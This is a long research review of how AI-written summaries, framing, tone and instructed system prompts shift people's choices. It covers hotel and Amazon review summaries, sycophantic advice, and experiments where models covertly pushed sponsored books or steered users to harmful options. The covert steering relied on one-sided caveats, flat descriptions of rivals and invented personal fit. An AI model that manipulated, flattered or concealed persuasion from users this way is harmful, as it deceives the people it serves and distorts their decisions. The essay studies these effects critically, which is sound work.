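Quan and Shen suggest that training models to be helpful and safe makes them default to positive language when they have few reviews to work from. The pattern fits this explanation, but it would also fit if TripAdvisor had told its model to be diplomatic about hotels, in which case the slant would be intentional. Data collected from the website can't distinguish the two.

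The evidence on the direction of slant is mixed. Models summarizing single electronics reviews omitted praise about as often as criticism, or more often, while TripAdvisor's summaries of whole sets of reviews were consistently more positive than the reviews themselves. These findings don't contradict each other, because the tasks, models and measures differ, but they don't support a general assumption that AI summaries are too positive.

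### What buyers did with the altered summaries

The published version of Alessa and colleagues' study also tested whether framing changes affect shoppers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or model-written summaries of those reviews. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading an original review. Alessa and colleagues also found that people would pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

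The published abstract describes people as "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points. In relative terms, they were about 62% more likely to buy (84 / 52 ≈ 1.62).

The researchers used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, and they selected extreme cases. Just 3.7% to 4.0% of review summaries from the original four models made that change. If each of those raised the buying rate by 32 percentage points and all other summaries had no effect, the average summary would raise it by a little over one point. The experiment is good evidence that a badly distorted summary can change what people say they will buy, but the 32-point increase is not an estimate of the effect of AI summaries in general.

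### Advice that follows the wording of the question

A model also reacts to how the user frames what they write. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which someone faces a serious decision about health, money, education and careers, or legal and consumer rights. In each scenario, the chance of a good outcome was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. One version of each scenario stated that chance ("80% chance of success"), and another stated the chance that the good outcome would not happen ("20% chance of not succeeding"). Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

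The answer differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases. Every model did this, though at very different rates:

| Model | Cases in which the recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

Advice flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain". In 92% of the 2,153 changes, the negative wording made the advice one step more discouraging: 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the positive wording to "no" under the negative one, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain".

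That is less alarming than a model that says "yes" to one patient and "no" to another with the same odds, but a user who hears "no" may drop a plan she would have considered if she had heard "it depends". Three people also rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced each answer. They found that the answers to negative wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 compared with 3.24 on a five-point scale) and were more directive (3.55 compared with 3.23).

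Some answers would change by chance if a user asked the same question twice. Zhang and colleagues measured this by running three of the models repeatedly on 32 scenarios written in more conversational language. Repeating the same wording changed the answer in 7.1% of comparisons, while switching the wording changed it in 34.3%. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the rate of change fell to 6.7%, about the level of chance. This is strong evidence that the models were reacting to which of the two probabilities the prompt gave. The conversational prompts produced about the same rate of change as the original templates, so the effect was not specific to those templates.

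It is not clear that the models are making a mistake. On Sher and McKenzie's account, someone who asks about her chance of failing may be revealing that she is more worried than someone who asks about her chance of succeeding, and a human adviser might reasonably consider that worry. But the user may then treat the reply as an independent opinion when it partly reflects her own mood. Zhang and colleagues also point out that consistent advice can be consistently bad, and most of their scenarios have no correct answer to compare the advice with.

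The study did not test choices as minor as booking a hotel. If the pattern carries over, an assistant would be more likely to recommend a hotel to a traveller who says that 80% of guests slept well than to one who says that 20% did not. A summary that happened to use one of these figures could also affect the assistant's later advice in the same chat.

### An experiment with Amazon's summaries

The strongest evidence on how readers respond comes from *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered experiment with 278 American adults. Amazon displays a short AI summary of customer reviews that begins "Customers say". The researchers edited the real summaries for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and a box of garbage bags by hand to create a positive and a negative version for each product. Both versions covered the same features in the same order with nearly the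 same sentences. For example, the camera has fast autofocus and a smooth menu in the positive version, but slow autofocus and a clunky menu in the negative one.

Participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy the product, which was meant to keep their own budgets and needs out of it. They saw the material in three stages:

1. The title, picture and description from the product's Amazon page.
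2. Either the AI summary or four customer reviews.
3. Whichever of the two they had not yet seen.

After each stage, participants rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, both on five-point scales. The reviews were real but shown without their star ratings. A positive set contained two five-star and two four-star reviews from the top of Amazon's ranking, and a negative set contained two one-star and two two-star reviews. Each participant saw every combination of positive and negative summaries and reviews, one for each product and always in the same order, so the summary and the reviews disagreed for half the products.

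This design measures directional influence, the change in a rating, counted as positive when it moves in the direction the text favors. Reading a one-paragraph summary shifted people's feelings about a product by 0.64 points on average and their intention to buy it by 0.61, both substantial changes on a scale that spans only four points.

The average hides a lot of variation. Wang and colleagues estimated how the shift depended on the summary's valence and on whether people read it before or after the reviews. Their estimates imply the following shifts for a reader with an average earlier rating:

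| Shift towards the summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary, feelings | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive summary, feelings | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Negative summary, intention to buy | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| Positive summary, intention to buy | 0.30 | 0.21 |

When people read a summary first, a negative one shifted their ratings almost five times as far as a positive one. People often give more weight to bad reviews than to good ones, but part of this difference may come from the rating scale. Everyone had already read the seller's description, which presumably made the product sound good. Someone who then gave it a 4 could raise the rating by only one point but lower it by three.

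The effect of order is harder to explain by the scale. Summaries lost much of their influence when they came second, while reviews had about the same influence in either position. Whichever comes second often repeats what the reader already knows, which leaves less room to move on the scale, but this applies to reviews as well as summaries. Wang and colleagues describe the summary as an *anchor*, an early piece of information that pulls later judgments towards it. They conclude that reviews can displace this anchor, but that a summary can't displace reviews.

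### When the summary and the reviews disagree

Wang and colleagues predicted that people would side with the AI summary when it conflicted with the reviews, but they found the opposite. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI". Disagreement between the two sources raised the influence of the reviews on people's feelings by about 0.67 points and the influence of the summaries by less than 0.1. When the sources conflicted, 46% of feelings ratings stayed the same after people read the summary, compared with 23% after they read the reviews.

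Trust in other people may not be the only reason, because the reviews were also longer and more vivid than the summaries. One camera owner described a shutter that jammed during a photoshoot and a client who had to get a full refund, while the summary reported only that customers were disappointed. The experiment didn't include an AI summary with stories like these or a flat paragraph written by a human, so it can't separate the effect of a text's source from the effect of its detail.

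Participants also seem to have underestimated the summaries' influence. After each product, they ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. Reviews came first by a wide margin, and summaries ranked no higher than the seller's description. In about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved their rating further. They made the reverse mistake in only about 5% of cases.

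This result is weaker than the others because Wang and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, and because "helpful" doesn't mean "influential". A shopper could be swayed by the summary, then find that the reviews support it, and sensibly call the reviews more helpful because they gave her reasons. But if people do misjudge what influenced them, warning them to distrust AI won't help much, since these participants already said they preferred the reviews.

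### How far the result carries over to real summaries

The summaries in this experiment differed in their factual claims as well as their descriptors. A camera's autofocus cannot be both fast and slow, whereas a street can be both "lively" and "noisy". The shift of 0.6 points therefore reflects both the claims and the wording, and changing only the adjectives would probably have less effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the edited summaries were also more one-sided than Amazon's real ones. Readers might react less strongly to a balanced summary.

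The experiment used products that a shopper can judge fairly well from a specification. A hotel is harder to judge before staying in it, which could make travellers rely more on other guests or on whatever summary they see. Participants also spent no money and were buying for a friend they had invented, so they had little reason to be careful.

In other respects the experiment may understate the problem. The survey put the reviews on the screen, so participants had to read them. On Amazon and in Google's search results, the AI summary comes first and the reader can stop there. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI summary in their search results were less likely to click on a link. Reading the reviews corrected the summary's influence very well in the experiment, but it can't help someone who stops at the summary. A careless "noisy" in the summary could therefore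 put off travellers who would have booked the hotel after reading its reviews.

### The tone of an explanation

A recommender can change the style of its explanation while keeping its overall verdict. For *Impact of Tone-Aware Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Okoso, Koide and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 15 films, 15 hotels and 15 household products and describe each in several tones, including neutral, formal, humorous, romantic and "attractive". The attractive tone used vivid adjectives and storytelling. Participants compared pairs of descriptions of the same item on qualities such as persuasiveness, trustworthiness and how much interest they created in the item.

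Expressive descriptions did better than plain ones on various measures. Tone affected almost every measure for hotels but had limited influence for films and products. The researchers had expected it to matter most for entertainment such as films, where a bad choice wastes only an evening, and least for products that people keep for years. The effects also varied with people's age and personality traits such as extraversion, so no single tone was best for everybody.

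The participants judged explanations and saw the versions side by side, which probably made stylistic differences look more important than they would be in use. A traveller sees only one version and may not notice its tone. Because the hotels were invented, earlier stays could not have influenced the participants' judgments, but the study also could not observe whether anyone went on to book one.

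A follow-up, *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), looked at decisions and varied the AI system's role. When the system gave a second opinion, its tone affected people's decisions regardless of their personal characteristics. When it acted as an assistant or an expert, the effect depended on the user, and older people were more susceptible. An assistant that adapts its tone to each user could therefore be more persuasive than these averages suggest.

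Explanations can also appeal to the user's history. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng et al., 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on film recommendations with 759 people. Explanations that referred to the user's past viewing made the recommendations easier to understand and raised people's intention to watch the films. They had little effect on how useful or emotionally satisfying people found the recommendations, and some users said in interviews that frequent references to their past choices felt excessive. The benefits were larger for people who were already keen on films and on the recommender. An explanation that fits the user's history also gives them real information about how well the film matches their tastes, so a stronger intention to watch is not in itself a sign of undue influence.

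### Flattering advice about one's own conduct

People also ask for an assistant's judgment of their own behaviour. Suppose the traveller booked the noisy hotel for her parents without checking, they had a miserable weekend, and she asks the assistant whether she was in the wrong. It can call her "thoughtful for organizing the trip" or "careless about the room". Both may be fair, but she would obviously prefer the first.

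*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them more than the facts warrant. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

In two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, participants either considered a conflict between people or discussed one from their own lives with a model. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who did not. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

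As with the edited Amazon summaries, the answers differed in their verdict as well as their wording, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of kind wording. They do suggest why flattery is hard to get rid of. A guest who trusted a flattering hotel description finds out about the bars on the first night, but someone who wrongly believes she was right in a quarrel may never be corrected, especially if she no longer feels any need to ring her parents.

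## Assistants instructed to favour certain options

A company can also slant an assistant on purpose through the *system prompt*, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts and that users normally don't see. For example, the company might instruct the travel assistant to steer people towards hotels that pay a commission. The model then generates wording such as "lively" without anyone at the company having to write it.

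*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on how well such instructions work. They took place in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. The assistants ran on five of the most capable models then available: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B.

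### The book-choice experiments

Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books and picked one, which they expected to receive. Logistical problems later forced the researchers to pay them the book's price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiments. In the chat versions, participants told the assistant what they wanted to read, and it searched the catalogue and showed them five books. The software chose one of the five at random to be "sponsored", so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality or how well it matched the request. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

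There were five conditions, with about 400 people in each:

- **Search placement.** Participants used an ordinary search page, with sponsored books at the top and no label on them.
- **Chat placement.** The assistant showed the sponsored book first, and every card carried the catalogue's own description.
- **Persuasion.** The system prompt told the model to push people strongly towards the sponsored book without revealing this, and the model wrote the descriptions.
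- **Labelled persuasion.** The model still pushed the sponsored book, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion.** The prompt told the model to persuade people without letting them notice, and to keep all the descriptions about the same length.

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. They then decided whether to keep the book or take a dollar, and decided again after the researchers explained the experiment and told them which books were sponsored.

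| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Kept the book | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference to how many people ended up with a sponsored book. The gap of 4.4 percentage points between search placement and chat placement was not statistically significant, and the rate under search placement was not significantly above chance. Telling the model to persuade raised the rate by 34.4 points over chat placement.

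### Differences between the models

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models within any condition, and conclude that this kind of persuasion is a general ability of current models. But only about 80 people used each model in each condition, so the experiments could easily have missed large differences. The share who chose a sponsored book varied a lot:

| Model | Chat placement | Persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
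|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.7% | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.5% | 67.9% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 25.9% | 64.2% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.0% | 62.5% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 21.0% | 63.7% | 48.1% |

Every model did much better than placement when it could persuade openly. When the models had to hide what they were doing, Gemini and Qwen still beat placement by 27 to 30 points, while the other three beat it by only 3 to 5. Those two models therefore account for almost all of the overall advantage of concealed persuasion. Some of this split may be chance, since each percentage in the table could be off by about ten points either way. Still, the separate results give less reason than the average does to think that any given model can steer people without their noticing.

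The models may also have been unusually compliant because the prompts for undisclosed persuasion included a statement that participants had consented to being deceived. A real travel company couldn't truthfully say that about its customers, and the experiments don't show how the models would have behaved without that statement.

### What the models wrote

To find out how the models persuaded people, two of the researchers read samples of the conversations and listed eleven strategies, six that promote a book and five that criticize one. Three newer models then checked every description for each strategy, and the researchers counted a strategy only when all three found it. They then compared how often each strategy appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and of the other books, a difference that is zero if a model treats all books alike.

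The table below gives the main differences in the persuasion condition, with invented examples in which the travel assistant promotes the hotel on the busy street. The alternative is the quieter hotel further out.

| Strategy | Example | Sponsored minus other books |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | "An unforgettable stay in the beating heart of the city" | +96 points |
| Personalisation | "Exactly the fun weekend you described" | +65 points |
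| Praise that nobody can check | "Regular visitors consider it a classic" | +43 points |
| Popularity as a selling point | "Hundreds of guests can't stop recommending it" | +33 points |
| Caveats and warnings | "Comfortable, though it may feel far from everything" | −55 points |
| Flat, minimal description | "A hotel in a residential district" | −42 points |

The most obvious step is the use of superlatives. These are stronger evaluative descriptors than "lively", and the models used them for almost every sponsored book and hardly any others. In the weighted-sum model, superlatives would raise the values that the traveller gives the busy hotel.

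Personalisation connects the option with what the user has said about herself. In one of the researchers' examples, a model tells a fan of *The Goldfinch* that she'll "feel right at home" with a sponsored book. The software had picked that book at random, so a model told to sell it had to find some connection with the reader's tastes, real or not. For the hotel, an assistant could use the traveller's request for "a fun weekend" to emphasise the bars over her sleep.

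An assistant can favour one option by adding caveats to its descriptions of the others. In the earlier example, the traveller who read "noisy but central" rated the busy hotel 5.8 and the quieter one 6.2. Suppose the assistant keeps its description of the busy hotel but warns that the quieter one "may feel far from everything". If she then lowers the quieter hotel's location score from 5 to 3, its overall rating drops to 5.6 (0.9 + 3.2 + 1.5). She books the busy hotel, which she still rates 5.8. A study that measured only her rating of the busy hotel would find no influence from the assistant.

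A flat description such as "a hotel in a residential district" is accurate, fairly neutral and free of criticism, but it gives the traveller no reason to want to stay there. In the persuasion condition, descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than the others. A reader could easily take the extra length to mean that there was more to like about the sponsored book.

Most of the slant doesn't require false statements. Demonstrably false praise was only 3 points more common for sponsored books than for others. Someone who checked each description separately would miss most of the slant, because it lies in how the descriptions differ from each other.

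### Praise and disparagement

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models persuaded people more by disparaging the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book. They used a *mediation analysis*, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the models' strategies. For each strategy, they estimated how the chance of choosing a sponsored book changed when the models went from using it equally for all books to using it as one-sidedly as possible, with the other strategies held constant.

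On this measure, one-sided caveats were associated with a 20.9-point higher chance of choosing a sponsored book, and flat descriptions of the alternatives with an 18.9-point higher chance. Among the promotional strategies, which included superlatives, only personalisation had a statistically significant association, with an 11.8-point increase.

However, this doesn't rule out an effect from superlatives, because the models used them for sponsored books in nearly every conversation, which left almost no conversations without them for comparison.

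The evidence on caveats is also hard to interpret because the models chose when to use them. Suppose a reader asks for a slow-burning romance, and the sponsored book happens to be the only one among the five. The model can truthfully warn her that the other four are not what she asked for, but she would have chosen the sponsored book anyway. Across many such conversations, caveats would predict the choice without causing it. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. To settle the question, an experiment would have to assign the strategies at random, with some assistants allowed only to praise and others only to add caveats.

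The concealed condition is some further evidence that flat descriptions matter. Its prompt required descriptions of similar length, and the difference in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by 20.5 points. But the models also cut back on personalisation (from 65 points to 33) and caveats (from 55 to 38), so any of these changes could explain why fewer people chose a sponsored book.

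The differences in strategy statistically accounted for 57% of the 20.5-point gap. When the researchers added measures of language such as length and confident tone, less than two points of the gap remained unexplained. But the uncertainty was large, and no single strategy remained statistically significant at the usual level in this fuller analysis. Flat description was also the hardest strategy to identify, as two human coders agreed on it less often than on any other.

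### More than a change of adjectives

The 34-point effect of persuasion is much larger than one would expect from swapping "noisy" for "lively", and it reflects much more than word choice. The persuasive model selected which facts to mention and how much to write about each book. It could also connect books with the reader's tastes and, occasionally, invent things. In the chat placement condition, the cards showed catalogue text, which the model could not edit.

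The instruction to persuade is almost certainly what moved people's choices, even though the experiments had no condition in which a model described all five books evenly in its own words. The software chose the sponsored books at random, so model-written descriptions would not favour them unless the model treated them differently. The experiments do not separate the effect of descriptors from the effect of everything else the instruction changed.

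For the same reason, Salvi and colleagues' comparison of the models' language doesn't show whether models are slanted by default. They report that descriptions of sponsored and other books were practically indistinguishable in the chat placement condition, and infer that models describe products evenly when they have no persuasive goal. But the cards showed catalogue descriptions and sponsorship was assigned at random, so the two groups of descriptions had to be similar whatever the models were like. The summaries of hotels and products discussed earlier are better evidence on this question.

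### Noticing the persuasion

In the persuasion condition, 22.3% of people said they had noticed bias. Even this probably overstates how many noticed the steering, because about 11% of people in the placement conditions also reported bias, though the descriptions there had none.

People who reported bias then picked the books they thought the assistant had favoured. In the persuasion condition, 80% of the books they picked were sponsored, compared with 24% to 38% in the placement conditions, where people were close to guessing. An accuracy score combining the two questions, which gives zero to everyone who reported no bias, was 17.9% for persuasion and 9.5% for concealed persuasion.

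The label and warning raised it to 35.1%, which still seems surprisingly low given that the screen named the sponsored books. Part of the reason may be that the question asked whether participants had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations. A person who has read "Sponsored" on a card may regard the book as an ordinary advertisement and answer no. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it to how the assistant was arguing. The low score therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of people overlooked the labels.

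### What the label did to choices

The share who chose a sponsored book was 61.2% without labels and warnings and 55.5% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with effects ranging from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so it does not show that labels have no effect. The two conditions came from different experiments a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less secure than one within a single experiment.

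Here too, the average doesn't show how the models differed. The rate fell by 12 to 14 points for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini and by 3 points for Qwen, but rose by 12 points for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 may have persuaded more readily when it didn't have to deceive anyone, or the rise may be due to chance. Even with the larger reductions, about half of participants chose a sponsored book, roughly twice the rate under placement.

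Even with the labels, the models used practically the same strategies as before, and occasionally presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality. For example, the assistant might tell a traveller that the hotel was "a sponsored partner, selected for its outstanding atmosphere".

Other studies also suggest that labels affect what people think of an assistant more than what they do. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Tang and colleagues on personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's answers. People often failed to notice undisclosed advertisements, but they trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive when it disclosed them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used the same flattering chatbot, some with no label and others with one of three banners. One banner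 warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The warnings changed people's view of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence.

### The book or a dollar

The keep-or-cash choice tested whether people wanted the books they had chosen. If the assistant had merely worn them down, they should have readily taken the dollar. But people in the persuasion conditions kept their books at least as often as the others, and no difference between conditions was significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models created genuine conviction.

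The test is fairly weak, because about two thirds of participants in every condition gave up the book for a dollar, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Most people apparently didn't care much which book they got, and people who don't care are presumably easier to steer. The catalogue also came from lists of the best books of the last two decades, and all five books on screen matched the reader's request. The sponsored book may have been about as good as the others, in which case a reader steered towards it lost very little, whereas a light sleeper steered to the hotel above the bars would lose much more.

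After people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept the book they had chosen fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points in chat placement and by 1.2 points in search placement (not significant). The fall was the same size with labels as without them, so people seem to have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

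The five-point drop is small partly because it is measured across all participants, most of whom had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. In the persuasion condition, about 152 people had kept their book, and 26 of them, or one in six, switched to the dollar after the explanation. Five people switched the other way. The share switching to the dollar was probably higher among people who had kept a sponsored book, since they had the most reason to feel misled. Most people kept their original choice, which may suggest that they found the steering acceptable, but a dollar gave them little reason to reconsider.

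The persuasion also had no visible effect on people's satisfaction. On a five-point scale, participants rated their overall experience 4.16 with both the persuasive assistant and chat placement, compared with 3.85 with the search page. They were about equally confident in all conditions that the book suited them. A company monitoring its assistant through customer ratings would therefore not see that it was steering people.

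The researchers note several limits to their work. Participants were not spending their own money, the experiments covered only e-books, and each person had a single session with the assistant. They add that random sponsorship may understate what a real advertiser could achieve, because an advertiser would show people products they were already inclined to buy.

### Steering people towards harmful options

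In the book experiments, a sponsored book was on average as good as the alternatives. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested options designed to be bad for the user. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations, either financial or emotional. The financial ones involved buying a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or clothes online. The emotional ones involved struggling with self-esteem, a conflict with a friend or criticism at work.

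Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the buyer's needs and budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated all four options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

All the assistants ran on GPT-4o. The neutral one was instructed to help the user. The manipulative one had a hidden target among the harmful options, and its prompt assigned 100 points for steering the user to that target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third assistant had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. A shift counted as harmful when the participant's favourite changed to a harmful option.

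| Share of cases | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: harmful shift | 28.3% or 35.8% | 61.4% or 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Financial: beneficial shift | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: beneficial shift | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract and results section give different values for two of the financial figures, so the table includes both. With either set, harmful shifts were more common with the manipulative assistant than with the neutral one, by 26 to 33 points for financial decisions and about 30 points for emotional ones.

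Some of the shifts counted as harmful were less harmful than that label suggests. For example, a switch from preferring the overpriced tracker to preferring the one with a subscription counts as a harmful shift, though the person may be no worse off. The neutral assistant was also trying to help people find the good option, so the gap reflects the difference between bad advice and good advice. The difference between bad advice and no advice could be smaller.

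### Where the two studies agree and differ

In both studies, assistants given a goal shifted people's choices without needing a list of persuasion tactics. Adding such a list made no detectable difference to how often people shifted towards harmful options in Sabour and colleagues' study, though with fewer than 40 people per group on average, it could have missed a modest benefit. The book assistants had no list and were only told to think of strategies that work. If a model is already persuasive, a company can build a persuasive assistant without a psychologist's help. However, even Sabour and colleagues' simpler manipulative assistant had more than a goal, because it also received the user's personality traits and instructions to reason about the user's beliefs and emotions.

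In both studies, most people saw nothing wrong. About 87% of participants found the manipulative assistant helpful with financial decisions, and 13% mentioned without prompting that it seemed to have an ulterior motive. When the assistant had the list of tactics, 29% did. The tactics made people more likely to suspect the assistant but did not make it noticeably more effective. The book study asked about bias directly, so the rates of suspicion in the two studies are hard to compare, but both are low for assistants told to push one option hard.

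The studies differ mainly in what participants had at stake and what the researchers measured. People in the book study expected to receive the book they chose. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, participants gave ratings on behalf of an imaginary person and couldn't lose any money or friends. They may have accepted advice they would have checked if their own savings were involved. But the options in that study differed more in quality, so it comes closer to showing that an assistant can lead people to choose something worse. Together, the studies make it likely that an instructed assistant can do this with real choices, but neither tested real choices where a mistake would have serious consequences.

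Salvi and colleagues cite earlier experiments on steering consumers, including a 2024 paper by Werner and colleagues whose title reports that conversational AI can steer consumers without detection. However, Salvi and colleagues describe the early experiments as limited to simple two-way choices or constrained laboratory settings.

Outside shopping, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with a model. These questions have correct answers, so the experiments test whether people can recognise advice that is definitely wrong. Without feedback, a model that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that always argued for the right answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed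 the model arguing for wrong answers 21% of the time. A traveller who books the noisy hotel gets only part of this feedback, because she never finds out how well she would have slept at the other one.

### Advertising in chat assistants

Companies have a reason to build assistants like the one in the book experiments, since models are expensive to run and advertising can help pay for them. According to Salvi and colleagues, major companies were experimenting with sponsored content in AI products by early 2026, although the industry had earlier called advertising in chat a "last resort". Their sources include OpenAI's announcement of advertising tests in ChatGPT and a Google help page on advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear with its search results.

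The effect on the user's ratings depends largely on whether the sponsor can influence the wording of the answer. If the travel assistant describes the hotels as it normally would and shows an advertisement in a separate box, the arrangement is closer to the placement conditions, where sponsorship had little effect. An arrangement in which the sponsorship enters the system prompt and changes how the assistant describes the hotels is closer to the persuasion conditions. An advertising policy that guarantees clear labels but doesn't cover wording would allow this second arrangement.

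A separate advertisement can still be persuasive. When Meguellati and colleagues asked 800 people to choose between AI-written and human-written advertisements that used appeals such as authority and scarcity, people preferred the AI version 59% of the time. But people who see an advertisement in its own box can discount it and still use the assistant's comparison of the hotels, which they can't do when the comparison itself is the advertisement. They also can't tell whether the word "lively" came from the guests' reviews or from a commission. To find out, they would need to see the system prompt or compare many answers with and without the sponsor.

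## How one judgment changes the next within a conversation

A chat assistant can ask questions as well as describe things. After telling the traveller about the hotel on the busy street, it might ask, "Does it sound lively?" The assistant learns something about her taste from her answer, but answering may also change how she judges the next thing she reads.

Part of any such effect would come from reading the word "lively", which she would also have done if the assistant had put it in a description. To isolate the effect of answering, psychologists show everyone the same material and ask for a judgment only some of the time.

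### Rating one thing before another

In experiments published in 2014 and 2015, Lee White, Emmanuel Pothos and others showed people pairs of items, one positive and one negative, such as smartphone advertisements or celebrities' faces. People always rated the second item, but sometimes they rated the first and sometimes they only looked at it. Their rating of the second item was more extreme when they had rated the first. A bad advertisement seemed worse after people had rated a good one than after they had only seen it, and a good one seemed better after they had rated a bad one. White, Pothos and Jarrett call this the *evaluation bias* in *The cost of asking* (2020).

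They then looked for it in a real workplace survey of 868 managers and professionals from 84 organisations. The survey asked people to think about the general state of their organisation and later asked, "How do you feel about your business unit's strategy?" Each person went through this sequence twice, with 88 other questions in between. One time they rated the organisation's state before rating the strategy, and the other time they only thought about it. All ratings used a seven-point scale.

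White and colleagues couldn't fix in advance which question would get the better rating, so they sorted people by their answers. These are the results of the first of four experiments, with 240 people:

| How people rated the organisation | People | Strategy, after rating the organisation | Strategy, after only thinking about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than the strategy | 41 | 4.46 | 5.15 |
| Lower than the strategy | 97 | 5.91 | 5.35 |
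| The same | 102 | 5.53 | 5.65 |

Rating the organisation seems to have pushed the strategy ratings away from it by 0.69 points in the first group and 0.56 in the second. The same pattern appeared in the other three experiments, one of them in Portuguese. White and colleagues also report larger shifts of 1.29 to 1.86 points, but these figures seem to exclude everyone whose rating did not move as predicted.

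However, the sorting could produce this pattern without any bias. Suppose a manager's real opinion of both the organisation and the strategy is 5, but on any given day she is equally likely to answer 4, 5 or 6. When she rates both, nine pairs of answers are equally likely. The organisation gets the higher rating in three of them (5 and 4, 6 and 4, 6 and 5), and the strategy ratings in those three average 4.33. Her strategy rating on the other occasion still averages 5. The gap of 0.67 points is almost exactly what the survey found, and it arises only because the sorting picks out occasions when her strategy rating happened to be low.

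White and colleagues argue that the sorting can't favour their hypothesis, but this is true only if ratings don't vary by chance. They ran a simulation with noisy ratings, but it tested only whether noise could hide a real bias, not whether it could create a false one. The survey is therefore weak evidence. The earlier laboratory experiments don't have this problem because the researchers established beforehand which items were positive and which were negative, though the first experiment had only 54 participants.

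### Clinicians and the second opinion

Wojciechowski, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive biases in clinical judgment*, also fixed their materials in advance. They gave 37 clinical psychologists, 36 psychiatrists and 33 psychology students in Poland eight patient summaries, each in two parts. In four of the summaries, one part suggested an eating disorder and the other did not. Participants rated how likely the patient was to have an eating disorder from 1 to 10, either after each part or only at the end.

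When the part suggesting a disorder came first, people who had judged that part gave a clearly healthier final rating than people who had not. When the healthy part came first, an earlier judgment made no detectable difference. The professionals were no less affected than the students.

Wojciechowski and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be anxious about wrongly diagnosing a disorder, but a misunderstanding could also explain the result. Someone who has already rated the first part may think the second question is only about the new part. If the new part is healthy, she will give a low rating, even though the symptoms in the first part still count. If the new part describes symptoms, she will give a high rating whether she considers one part or both. This would explain why the difference appeared in only one order.

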